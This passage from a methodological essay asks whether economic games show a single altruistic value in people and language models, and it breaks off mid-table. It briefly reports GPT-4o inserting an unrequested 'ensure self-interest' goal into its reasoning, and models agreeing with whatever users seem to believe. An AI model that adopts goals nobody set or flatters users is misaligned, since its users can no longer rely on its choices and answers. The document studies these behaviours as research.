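Perhaps the standard games predict so little because they leave out what matters in real decisions. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) tested this by changing the dictator game step by step until it resembled a charity collection. They recruited 440 people from a university subject pool in Barcelona. On the first day, most played one or two of the four games below, each with about €5 to give or keep.

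A few days later, the participants came back for unrelated tasks and received €15 in cash. As they left through a campus square, an assistant with a collection bucket asked each of them to donate to a charity. About half gave nothing, and nobody gave more than €5. A few weeks after that, they received an email about volunteering opportunities. The researchers scored each person's interest from 0 to 4, based on which links they clicked and whether they said they wanted to take part.

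| Game | Recipient | Source of the money | How people gave | Correlation with street donations | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another participant | Experimenter | On a computer | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 2 | A charity | Experimenter | On a computer | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 3 | A charity | Earned by typing | On a computer | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| 4 | A charity | Earned by typing | Into a bucket, face to face | 0.65 | 0.03 |

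Changing the recipient to a charity didn't bring giving in the game closer to giving in the square. Many people who later gave nothing in the square were generous to the charity in Game 2, when the money came from the experimenter. The match improved much more when people had to earn the money first, which made them treat it more like their own. Giving face to face added a small further improvement, but it wasn't significant.

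Playing the games doesn't seem to have changed what people did in the square, since control groups who never played made similar donations. Different people played the later games, so differences between the groups could explain some of the rise from 0.18 to 0.58, but the rise is so large that they probably don't explain all of it.

By Game 4 the two acts were nearly the same, which makes the correlation of 0.65 less remarkable than it would be for two separate acts. In both, a woman with a bucket asked for money for a well-known charity, using almost identical words, just after the participant had received cash for taking part in a study. People who always say no to collectors would say no both times. The result shows that people are consistent when a situation repeats, which separate habits would also predict.

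The volunteering results fit that reading. None of the four games significantly predicted interest in volunteering, and the two that best predicted donations had the weakest correlations with it. The two field behaviours, street donations and interest in volunteering, were also nearly uncorrelated. Their correlation was 0.02 among 366 people, and with a sample that size, a true correlation much above 0.12 is unlikely.

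But clicking on links is a crude measure of willingness to volunteer. More than 60% of people never opened the first link, and some of them may not read university email. A generous student with little money and a lot of free time could also ignore the bucket and sign up to help. So the figure of 0.02 shows that one generous act can be almost useless for predicting another, even when both involve charities, but it doesn't prove that generosity has no common source.

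### The case for averaging many acts

Psychologists argued over a similar question about people in the person–situation debate, which began in earnest with Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Critics of personality traits pointed out that people's behaviour varies a great deal between situations. If someone is honest in one place and dishonest in another, calling them "an honest person" may explain very little. Defenders of traits, including Seymour Epstein and J. Philippe Rushton, replied that a single act is a bad measure of a trait. Whether someone gives to a collector depends on their mood, whether they are late, and what they think of the charity. Over many acts, these influences tend to cancel out, and what the acts have in common becomes easier to see.

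The effect of averaging can be large. Suppose any two kind acts correlate at *r*, and a researcher compares the average of *k* acts with the average of *k* different ones. The two averages then correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.14 and ten acts on each side, this comes to 0.62. A tendency that is barely visible in single acts can therefore predict a person's general conduct quite well. But averaging can only reveal a common tendency that already exists, and a weaker one takes more acts to detect. With *r* = 0.02, ten acts on each side give only 0.17, and reaching 0.5 would take 49 on each side.

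The choice of acts to average also matters. Suppose ten games correlate at 0.4 with one another, while ten everyday acts correlate at only 0.14 with one another and with the games. The average of the games then correlates at 0.43 with the average of the everyday acts, compared with 0.62 if the games also correlated at only 0.14 with one another. The games partly repeat each other, so each extra game adds less than a new kind of situation would. McAuliffe and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.51 among the eighteen choices in their experiment, and they treat this as a reason to doubt that the games would predict much elsewhere. For a broad trait, they cite advice to look for measures that correlate at only about 0.15 to 0.20, since such measures are more likely to cover its full range.

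They also argue that some researchers test the games unfairly by using one narrow choice to predict broad conduct, or conduct in a very different situation. They expect two measures to correlate strongly only when both measure the same thing at the same level of generality. A single dictator game should therefore predict similar decisions, and a broad set of cooperative choices should predict another broad set. They add that a correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 is compatible with a shared cause, since each choice also has other causes.

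The best recent support for this reply comes from a second paper by the researchers behind the street collection, *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023). They tracked people's everyday prosocial acts for 14 days while the same people played three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but the predictions became much better as the researchers averaged over more acts and more rounds. They concluded that the games do capture dispositions that matter in daily life. Participants reported their own everyday acts, so part of the agreement could reflect a wish to appear kind, but that wish alone wouldn't obviously make single acts so hard to predict.

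In *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues combined people's choices across many rounds of three games with different payoffs. They compared these choices with a wide set of self-reported behaviours, including donations, commuting and environmental habits.

The aggregation argument seems right about what a trait is. Calling someone generous usually means that they often do generous things, and one refusal doesn't make that false. But even on this view, a trait may be a poor guide to any particular act, and sometimes the particular act is what we need to predict. Mei's suggestion that chatbots might suit caregiving is a prediction about one kind of work. If chatbots resemble people in this respect, even a real general tendency would not justify that prediction without evidence from caregiving or something close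 to it.

### What kind of tendency the games measure

Averaging across many acts can show that they have a common cause, but not what that cause is. Politeness or concern for reputation could affect as many kinds of situations as altruism could.

In their 2017 study of 340 people, Zhao and colleagues used questionnaires to measure compassion, or emotional concern for others, separately from politeness, which covers respect for others and restraint of aggressive impulses. Gifts in the dictator game correlated at 0.20 with politeness and 0.13 with compassion. Once the researchers controlled for politeness, the link with compassion almost disappeared. Honesty-humility, a trait that includes fairness and a lack of greed, had the strongest correlation, at 0.30.

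Compassion mattered more when participants could spend their own points to compensate the victim of a selfish dictator. It correlated at 0.27 with the amount spent, compared with 0.11 for politeness. These differences are not large, and the researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction. Still, the pattern fits the idea that splitting money with an anonymous stranger depends largely on manners, while helping someone who has just lost out depends more on sympathy.

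The traits that predict giving also depend on whether it costs the giver money. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* (Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie, 2016) reports two earlier experiments, with 560 people, that compared dictator games with a game in which players chose how much another player received while their own payoff stayed fixed. The second game is close to the free button that sends a stranger $100. Honesty-humility predicted giving only when it was costly. People prone to irritability and anger gave less when giving was free, but not when it was costly. Politeness was the only trait that predicted giving in all the games, and compassion did not predict it even when giving was free. If people in these experiments have a general tendency to give, politeness is a better candidate for it than compassion.

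Thielmann and colleagues' meta-analysis of 770 studies, covering 51 personality traits and six games, offers a broader explanation of why different games bring out different traits. No trait had an average correlation with prosocial behaviour above 0.26 or below −0.18. The researchers argue that a trait affects behaviour only where the situation allows it to be expressed. Some games let a player exploit someone else, some let a player return a favour or a slight, and some require a player to depend on others without knowing what they will do. A game may also involve a conflict between short-term and long-term interests. Most of the traits that predicted behaviour had a plausible link to one of these features, above all the chance to exploit someone.

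This helps explain how someone with a stable value could behave unevenly. A person who hates taking advantage of others might share in a dictator game and still refuse to lend a phone, because refusing doesn't exploit anyone. But this kind of explanation can be too easy to use, because researchers have never agreed on which field behaviours the games should predict, as Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) point out in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*. Researchers can explain a correlation with an analogy if they find one, or say that the game was never about that behaviour if they don't.

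To make such tests more systematic, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla collected researchers' expectations about which field settings the games should relate to. They reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals and found that 34 mentioned such settings, ranging from charity and taxation to tipping and choosing a tattoo. The most common category, social and household interactions, appeared in only about a third of those 34 papers. They also extended the review to more journals using ChatGPT-4o and surveyed experimental economists, and found a similar set of settings. The resulting list suggests where to test the games, but expert expectations are not evidence that the games will predict anything there.

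Researchers who claim that a model holds a value, such as altruism, could take the same precaution by naming, before they test the model, the tasks where that value should make a difference and the tasks where it shouldn't. Otherwise, they could easily dismiss a failure to help in some new task as irrelevant.

Human studies provide evidence of a modest general tendency to cooperate, which appears across several games and, with enough averaging, in people's accounts of their daily lives. The evidence that this tendency is altruism is much weaker, because politeness and concern for reputation explain much of the same evidence. Consistent giving across a few money games is also the easiest kind of consistency to find. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez's participants gave consistently across games, but their choices in the games didn't predict which of them would lend a stranger a phone.

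## Choosing what to compare and getting a reliable score

The human studies measured consistency by correlating scores across people. A single language model doesn't provide that variation, even if we run it a hundred times, because all its answers are draws from one distribution. If a model usually gives $50 and happens to give $60 on its seventeenth run of the dictator game, we can't use that to predict its seventeenth run of the trust game. The correlation across runs would therefore be near zero even for a perfectly altruistic model.

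Researchers can test cross-task consistency in four ways. They can compare many models, give one model many personas, look for one set of utility weights that predicts a model's choices in every task, or change something in the model and see whether its behavior changes in every task. "Consistent" means something different in each case, so a model can be consistent in one sense but not in another.

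### Many models

The method closest to the one used with people treats each model as one participant. A researcher gives, say, 24 models a dictator game and a public goods game and correlates the two sets of scores. A high correlation means that whatever makes one model give more than another in the first game also does so in the second.

That describes differences between models, and it may not hold within any one of them. If all 24 had the same general altruism, they wouldn't differ, so there would be no correlation to find. Conversely, some developers might train hard for niceness and so instil two separate habits, splitting money evenly and contributing to groups. The two habits would then correlate across models even though no model had a single value that produced both.

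Twenty-four is also a small number. To find the uncertainty in a correlation *r* from *n* subjects, statisticians convert it to

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

For *r* = 0.50 and *n* = 24, *z* is 0.549 and the standard error is 0.218. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to *r* gives a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.75. In people, the low end is comparable to the weak correlation between games and field behaviour, and the high end to the correlation between two rounds of the same game. Narrowing the interval to roughly 0.4 to 0.6 would take more than 200 models.

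The calculation also assumes that the models are independent, but models from the same family are not. They often share training text and methods, and sometimes one is a retrained copy of another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on investment choices, but they came from only six developers. If a study's 24 models were six groups of near-copies, it would have about six independent subjects, and the interval around 0.50 would run from −0.52 to 0.93.

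Even models from different companies may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to any value. In *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had ratings with the same sign for each of twelve tasks they could choose between, though the ratings sometimes differed greatly in strength. *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper on several model families, found that answers to preference questions become more human-like as models get larger or more advanced. Answers to any two such questions could therefore correlate across models just because both vary with model size.

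Li and Shirado's results are an example of this danger. They tested four model families, each with and without explicit reasoning (generating intermediate steps before answering). Across all eight versions, dictator gifts and public goods cooperation correlate at 0.46. The correlation is −0.38 among the four versions without reasoning and 0.13 among the four with it. Most of the overall correlation comes from the gap between the two groups, because the reasoning versions gave less in both games. With so few models, these figures are all very uncertain (the interval around 0.46 runs from −0.36 to 0.88), but a researcher who saw only the overall correlation might have taken it as evidence of a general trait.

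### Many personas in one model

A researcher can also create variation within one model by telling it to be a nurse, a miser or a generous stranger, and then check whether the personas that give more in one game also give more in the next. Each persona serves as a subject, so the researcher can create as many subjects as the study needs.

When a model is told to play a persona, obedience alone would make its scores agree across games. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) reports that, in trust games, chatbots generally exchanged less money when playing a selfish persona and more when playing an unselfish one. A model that understands the word "selfish" and follows instructions will give little in every game, and across personas its scores will correlate strongly. Because the shared instruction produces this correlation, we can't conclude from it that the model is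 selfish or unselfish by nature. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) treat persona prompts as a test of whether GPT models can turn instructions to be altruistic or selfish into matching play.

Personas that never mention generosity make obedience less obvious, but a model told it is a nurse can still infer how people expect nurses to behave. Personas also may not change giving reliably. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, Ma (2024) assigned human-like personas to models in dictator games and found that the results depended on the model and the prompt, with no clear pattern.

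Explicit personas are still useful for checking whether a game is sensitive to a model's values. If a model gives the same amount when told to be selfish as when told to be generous, its score in that game is unlikely to reflect subtler differences in its values.

### One set of weights, or one intervention

Researchers can also test a single model on its own by estimating its utility weights from some tasks and using them to predict its choices in others. For a linear altruist, *w* is the value of another player's dollar relative to one's own. A model that keeps everything in the standard dictator game, but gives when the experimenter doubles the gift, must have a *w* between 0.5 and 1. With that *w*, it would also contribute in the four-player public goods game with a doubled pot, where giving is cheaper, and send money as a trust game investor, even if the banker can return nothing. If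 it keeps its money in either game, no single *w* fits all its choices.

A formula fitted to one model's choices can directly test whether that model holds a unified value, provided that the tasks separate the motives that might be at work. Abels and colleagues built their public goods game so that in some versions a contribution harms the environment. Concern for the partner and concern for the environment then predict opposite choices. Without such conflicts, a formula for fairness may predict the choices in every task as well as a formula for altruism does. A formula with enough free weights will also fit almost any data, so it should be tested on tasks that weren't used to fit it.

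Interventions, such as the steering that Zhang and colleagues used, give better evidence about causes. Buchanan and Foster intervened by retraining Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on investment choices that reflected a chosen attitude to risk, and the model's later choices closely matched that attitude. A comparable experiment on altruism would train a model to give more in dictator games only, then test it in other games. If it gave more in all of them, the training must have changed something the model uses across these games. That might not be regard for others, and the model may not have relied on it before the training.

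For a claim about a particular model, shared weights and interventions seem to be better evidence than either kind of correlation. All four methods still need scores that reflect more than incidental details of the prompt.

### How noise hides or imitates agreement

Reliability is the share of variation in a score that recurs when a researcher measures the same thing again. Low reliability weakens the correlation between two scores according to the attenuation formula:

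observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between dictator and public goods scores is 0.50, and the scores' reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. The observed correlation will be about 0.50 × √0.30, or 0.27. With 24 models, the 95% interval around 0.27 runs from −0.15 to 0.61, so a researcher could easily conclude that the games have nothing in common. Dividing by √0.30 brings the estimate back to 0.50 but also widens the interval, which now runs from −0.27 to an impossible 1.11, so the correction can't make up for a small sample.

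The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated, which is often doubtful for language models. For example, a model that favours the first option listed will look generous in every game that lists the generous option first. Errors like this raise the observed correlation instead of lowering it.

Reliability also depends on what the researcher repeats. GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99% of Li and Shirado's dictator trials, but every trial used the same wording, so the result doesn't show whether the model would be as consistent across different wordings. Neutral rewordings are a harder and more relevant test. Averaging over them makes the score more reliable, for the same reason that averaging over many kind acts does with people. If one wording has a reliability of 0.5, the average of ten has a reliability of 0.91.

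A score can fail to distinguish models reliably even when each model's answers are steady. If every model gives between 49% and 50%, the differences are so small that a trivial wording effect can reorder the models. The dictator game is especially prone to this because so many models give half. Tests of people can also be unreliable. Nitsch (2022) examined measures of how rational people's economic choices are and called the outlook for them "sobering".

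### What changes a model's answers

*Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check on wording in dictator games. It gave eight models ten neutral versions of the prompt, ten times each, and also varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's message. Most models tended toward an even split. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's split changed sharply after small rewordings, and the model was far more generous when the prompt said "BTC" than when it said "Bitcoin". Replacing a short system prompt with a long one written for DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini. Some of a model's apparent altruism may therefore come from its instructions.

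Repeating an instruction can change the result. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) began their ultimatum prompt by asking the model to respond as if it were human. In a second version, they repeated the request near the end, and offers rose in seven of ten models.

Polachek and colleagues' dictator results are also hard to reconcile with other studies. DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing in their experiment but gave 27.6% on average in Li and Shirado's. The most likely reason is that they adapted their instructions from a human experiment designed to elicit low offers, and included a statement that giving the minimum leaves the player with the most money. Anyone comparing models across published studies could mistake a difference like this for a difference in values.

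Buchanan and Foster measured how option order and an irrelevant third option affect choices about risk, not giving. Their twelve models chose between portfolios with different returns and risks, answering with a single letter and no reasoning. When both options were the same portfolio, an unbiased model would have chosen A and B equally often. Several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, put nearly all their probability on one letter. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this in their other tests by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results, an easy precaution that works just as well for games.

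They then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. It should have made no difference to the choice between the original two. They scored each model with

index = 2/(1 + e^|D|)

where D is the change in the log odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. A score of 1 means no change. The averages ran from 0.920 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct down to 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4. In a single comparison, a score of 0.920 corresponds to odds that shift by about 17%, and a score of 0.122 to odds that shift about fifteenfold.

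Even so, the models almost always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings rarely formed cycles. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of the options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. If the same holds for giving, a score that weights each possible gift by its probability, such as Zhang and colleagues' 46.4%, is less reliable than one that records only which option a model prefers.

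The form of the answer can matter even more than the wording. In Alexander and Kling (2026), *Validity Without Ground Truth*, six models advised a household on paying for cleaner rivers and lakes, in a survey that economists had already used with people. With a household income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes to a tax of $3,000 a year in every draw, which implies a value of at least $3,000. When the question was instead the most the household should pay, and its income was $100,000, Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650.

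The answer format also affects how models divide things between people. Hosseini and Khanna, in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that some models behaved very differently when picking a division from a menu than when coming up with one. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that limiting the length of the answer changed how models allocated resources. If a study uses a menu for one game and an open question for another, a model's answers could disagree because of the format rather than the games.

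Task difficulty can also affect the comparison, because a model may misread the rules. Five of the ten models in Polachek and colleagues' study gave more as dictators than they offered as ultimatum proposers. Proposers have a reason to offer more than dictators, since their offers can be rejected, so this result suggests that the five models missed the difference between the games. If so, the difference between their two scores reflects their understanding of the rules as well as their values.

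### Answering with and without reasoning

In all four model families that Li and Shirado tested, the version with explicit reasoning was less generous in all three games of giving and cooperation, although some of the drops were small.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Average dictator gift | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
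| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41.0% → 32.1% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

The other three games measured how willing a model was to give up money to punish someone, either by rejecting a low ultimatum offer or by spending money to penalise someone who had failed to cooperate. Reasoning reduced punishment in the OpenAI and Google models. In the DeepSeek and Claude models, it reduced punishment in the game where the model itself had been wronged but increased punishment in the other two.

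One change lowered giving in every game, which could mean that it weakened a unified value. It could also mean that the model spent more steps working out its own payoff, without any change in how much it values other people's gains. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o divide the public goods decision into steps, cooperation fell from 96% to 33% with fifteen steps. In one trial with five steps, the last step in the model's plan was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", so the model had assumed a selfish goal before it reached its decision.

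A model tested with and without reasoning is one subject if the underlying model stays the same. GPT-4o is the same network whether or not a prompt asks it to work in steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the same model with extended thinking on or off. Each is a single subject under two conditions, like a person who answers quickly and then after a pause. GPT-4o and o1 are different models from one developer, so they are better treated as related subjects. Researchers should not count either kind of pair as two independent data points.

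Even if we treat a model with and without reasoning as one subject, we still have to ask which answer better reflects its values. *Sparks of Rationality* favours the answer given after reasoning. It reports that models satisfy the axioms of rational choice more often when they reason first, and that those without reasoning often fail basic tests. This is a good argument when a quick answer comes from misreading the game, but a weaker one when reasoning introduces a goal that nobody asked for, as GPT-4o's plan did. Reasoning also doesn't lower every number. In Alexander and Kling's survey, it multiplied Claude Haiku 4.5's open-ended answers by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3. It seems safest to report both conditions and to claim a general value only if it is visible in both, or if the value itself would predict the change between them.

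### Models that know the games

As with people, familiarity with the games may change how a model plays, and its training data may include published prompts. Zhang and colleagues' dictator prompt has almost the same wording as the one in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), which follows Mei and colleagues and also opens with "Hi, let's play a game". Any model trained after these papers appeared could have seen the question together with the usual answers.

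A reasoning transcript published by Polachek and colleagues is direct evidence that at least one model, DeepSeek-R1, recognises a game. Their instructions never use the name "ultimatum game", but the first sentence of the transcript does. The transcript then mentions studies in which people sometimes reject low offers, and many experiments in which proposers offer around 30–40%.

In that transcript, the model used the research it recalled to predict what a responder would accept, which is a sensible use of knowledge. It would be a bigger problem if a model gave something in a dictator game because it remembered that people usually do. Its score would then reflect what it had read about players, and the same would be true in every other famous game. This is another shared error that could make the scores from several games agree.

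The natural remedy is to disguise the game. Alexander and Kling withheld the published name of the water-quality scale from their models, though they note that this only limits the risk. Einwiller and colleagues used litres of water and kilograms of rice instead of money, which is a similar approach. A researcher could go further and put the same payoffs in an unfamiliar story, then compare the answers with those to the textbook version. A large gap would suggest that the textbook score depends partly on recall, but it wouldn't prove this, because a new story can also change what a reasonable person would do.

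### Coherent choices and a single value

Some researchers think that language models already show unified values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's stated preferences across many scenarios fit one consistent utility function. They found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, which they describe as the emergence of value systems. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT's choices about risk, time, sharing and food were largely consistent with maximising some utility function in each domain, and more consistent than people's choices. In a later column of the same title, Chen and Liu (2025) add that the consistency scores are sensitive to how the researcher frames the choice.

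More recent work partly supports the trend. The two newest models that Alexander and Kling tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scorable test of economic theory. For example, they voted yes less often as the tax rose, while two older models voted yes at almost any price. But the two new models also valued the same improvements at about four and six times the human average. Alexander and Kling conclude that coherent answers are not necessarily correct, and note that a model could pass by following a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of household income.

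Asking for the same preference in two ways can produce contradictory answers. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes models whose preference between two gambles reverses depending on whether they are asked to choose one or to price them. Either format alone might seem to show a stable preference. The post warns against relying only on the highest reasoning settings to fix this. It also raises the possibility that models learned the pattern from published examples of preference reversal, which would make it another case of recall.

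None of this refutes Mazeika and colleagues' finding that preferences become more coherent as models improve. But coherence within one kind of question is a weaker property than a single value across tasks. Suppose a model equalises payoffs when it splits money with a partner but maximises total output when it distributes resources within a group. Its choices could be perfectly consistent within each task, and a utility function would fit each, but the two functions would express different values. Real models may do something similar. The models Einwiller and colleagues tested mostly split money evenly, whereas *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* found that most models put group productivity first, even though this produced severe inequality. The two studies used different models in different roles, so this is only a hint.

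A single utility function could describe choices in both a dictator game and a group project by valuing a stranger's dollar differently in each. The axioms of rational choice allow this because they only require a chooser's preferences to be consistent with one another. A model has a unified altruistic value only if the weight it puts on other people's gains carries over from one task to another, and testing that requires comparing tasks.

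## Testing agreement and distinctness with a matrix of measures

If the weight a model puts on other people's gains carries over from one task to another, its scores in different tasks should agree. But scores can also agree because the tasks share a format or both measure something other than altruism. Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of intelligence and personality. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed measuring several constructs by several methods, putting all the correlations in one table and comparing them. Researchers still use this solution.

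One of Campbell and Fiske's examples shows how a single method can mislead. Burwen and Campbell had measured people's attitudes toward their fathers and their bosses, which might both come from a general attitude toward authority. In interviews, the two attitudes correlated at 0.64. They had also measured both attitudes with a check-list of descriptive traits. Attitude toward the father in the interview correlated at only 0.19 with attitude toward the boss on the check-list, and the reverse pairing correlated at 0.08. The check-list was unreliable, which lowers all its correlations, but the interview and check-list measures of attitude toward the father still correlated at 0.40. Campbell and Fiske concluded that there was no evidence of a general attitude toward authority, though the 0.64 alone might have seemed to confirm one. A claim that generosity in several money games comes from one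 altruistic value has the same form as the claim that both attitudes come from a general attitude toward authority.

### The procedure

For altruism in language models, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose at least two constructs, such as altruism and compliance, and at least two methods that differ as much as possible.
2. Measure every construct by every method on the same set of models, and enter the correlation between each pair of scores in a table. This is the multitrait-multimethod matrix.
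3. Check that altruism measured one way correlates with altruism measured the other way. The correlation should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
4. Check that this correlation is higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by different methods.
5. Check that it is also higher than the correlations between different constructs measured by the same method.

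Step 3 tests convergent validity, and steps 4 and 5 test discriminant validity. Step 4 requires only that altruism in games predict altruism elsewhere better than it predicts, say, compliance elsewhere. Campbell and Fiske thought this requirement might seem too obvious to state, but found that published tests often failed to meet it.

Step 5 is harder to pass because two scores from the same method are both affected by that method's quirks, which raises their correlation. Most of the personality measures that Campbell and Fiske examined failed it. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the constructs to show the same pattern of correlations throughout the matrix, but that check needs at least three constructs.

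The classic failure to show distinctness is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests, which covered memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The social intelligence scores therefore agreed at least as well with scores for general mental alertness as with one another.

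Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original procedure uses raw correlations, which measurement error distorts, and doesn't formally test whether one correlation exceeds another. Their version uses several indicators of each score to estimate correlations corrected for measurement error, then tests the differences between them. They demonstrate it on data from 18,047 students. A study of a few dozen models would be too small for this method, but it could at least report how uncertain each comparison is.

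### Why four money games are nearly one method

Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a scale. Agreement between very similar methods is evidence of reliability, and agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. Agreement among the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, as researchers usually give them to language models, is close to the reliability end because each prompt describes an anonymous partner, a sum of imaginary money and a payoff rule, then asks for a number. All four games are also famous enough to appear in training data. A model could therefore pick middle numbers, repeat typical human choices from its training data or treat imaginary dollars as worthless in every game.

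The games differ, so agreement among them is some evidence that a score isn't specific to one set of rules. But they are still similar tests, like two halves of the same exam, so their agreement doesn't show that the score would hold on a different kind of test.

Research on AI benchmarks suggests that shared format can matter more than shared subject. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they estimated how much a shared answer format and a shared concept each contributed to agreement, and found coefficients of 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they classified format only by whether a language model scored the benchmark, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept effect disappeared. They also found that one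 benchmark's rankings for gender bias agreed better with its own rankings for racial bias than with another benchmark's rankings for gender bias.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix for language models whose methods are changes to the prompt, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, assigning a persona or extending the conversation. These changes help find unstable scores. But a paraphrased dictator game is still the same task, so agreement between paraphrases is evidence of reliability.

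A better second method would be an agent task, such as deciding whether to use limited steps to fix another agent's mistake. The agent acts instead of naming a number, risks failing its own task instead of losing imaginary money, and leaves a log that researchers can score. The two methods are not fully independent, because the same model reads a text prompt in both, but Campbell and Fiske accept that independence is a matter of degree.

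### What altruism has to be distinguished from

A matrix can only show that altruism is distinct from the other constructs in it. Campbell and Fiske warn that "no dependable generalization" beyond those is possible. In their example, social poise would be easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but it also needs to be distinguished from leadership. Similarly, a matrix for altruism should include constructs that could plausibly produce the same gifts, rather than one like chess skill, which nobody expects to track altruism scores.

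At least five qualify, and researchers could measure each of them in both games and agent tasks.

| Rival | Possible measure in games | Possible measure in agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing fairness | Money spent to punish a dictator who short-changed someone else | Steps spent correcting an uneven division of work between two other agents |
| Compliance with what the prompt seems to want | How far a hint changes the way the model splits $100 between two accounts of its own | How often the agent follows a hint about something trivial, such as a file name |
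| General helpfulness | How well the model explains the payoffs to a player who asks | How well the agent does the job its user assigned |
| Risk tolerance | Money staked on a gamble with no other player | How often the agent picks a fast but unreliable method when only its own job is at stake |
| Naming round or middle numbers | How often the model answers 0, 50 or 100 when splitting $100 between its own accounts | How often the agent picks round numbers for settings that affect nobody |

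The compliance and number measures are designed not to involve other people. If the compliance score measured the effect of a hint to be generous, altruism could influence it too, and a high correlation would be hard to interpret.

Risk tolerance matters most for the trust game, where the banker may not return the money sent. It can't explain a gift in the dictator game, where the outcome is certain. The number habit can have little effect on whether an agent fixes another agent's mistake, so an agent task partly rules it out as an explanation.

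Compliance and helpfulness are harder to rule out because they could affect both games and agent tasks. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes several forms of compliance. Training on human ratings can make models favour whatever the user seems to believe, and some models agree with contradictory statements, such as "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". Lin also notes that a vague prompt lets the model respond to cues the researcher never intended, while a very specific one may instead measure how well the model follows instructions.

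General helpfulness may be just as broad. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote questionnaire items about twelve areas of model behaviour, such as refusing too much and adding unrequested detail. The largest group of items whose scores rose and fell together across models drew on eleven of the twelve areas, and Contreras describes it as a "good assistant" factor. A tendency that broad could easily affect an altruism score. To separate altruism from general helpfulness, the agent task should involve help that no user has asked for and that makes the agent's own job harder.

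People who give more in dictator games also tend to spend more on punishing unfair splits, so a positive correlation between altruism and enforcing fairness would not be surprising. The altruism scores should still agree more closely with each other than with the fairness scores. Choices on which an altruist and an equaliser would differ also help to distinguish the two values.

Adding rival constructs makes the test more informative but also noisier. Six constructs and two methods produce 12 scores and 66 correlations. The correlation between the two altruism scores then has to exceed ten correlations across methods and ten within methods. With only 24 models, the largest of ten correlations would typically be around 0.3 even if all the true values were zero. It is therefore better to measure a few serious rivals well than to include every possible one.

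Desai and colleagues' relabelling test is a useful supplement. They take a benchmark, average the size of its correlations with benchmarks for a rival concept, and subtract the average for its own concept. A positive result suggests that the benchmark has the wrong label. For the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, the difference was 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23) with reasoning as the rival concept. The correct answer to many BBQ questions is "not answerable", so a model can fail through bad reasoning as well as bias. Researchers could run the same test on dictator-game gifts, with compliance or helpfulness as the rival concept.

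### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has measured altruism and compliance in a set of models, using both money games and agent tasks. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Altruism, games | Compliance, games | Altruism, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, games | 0.60 | | |
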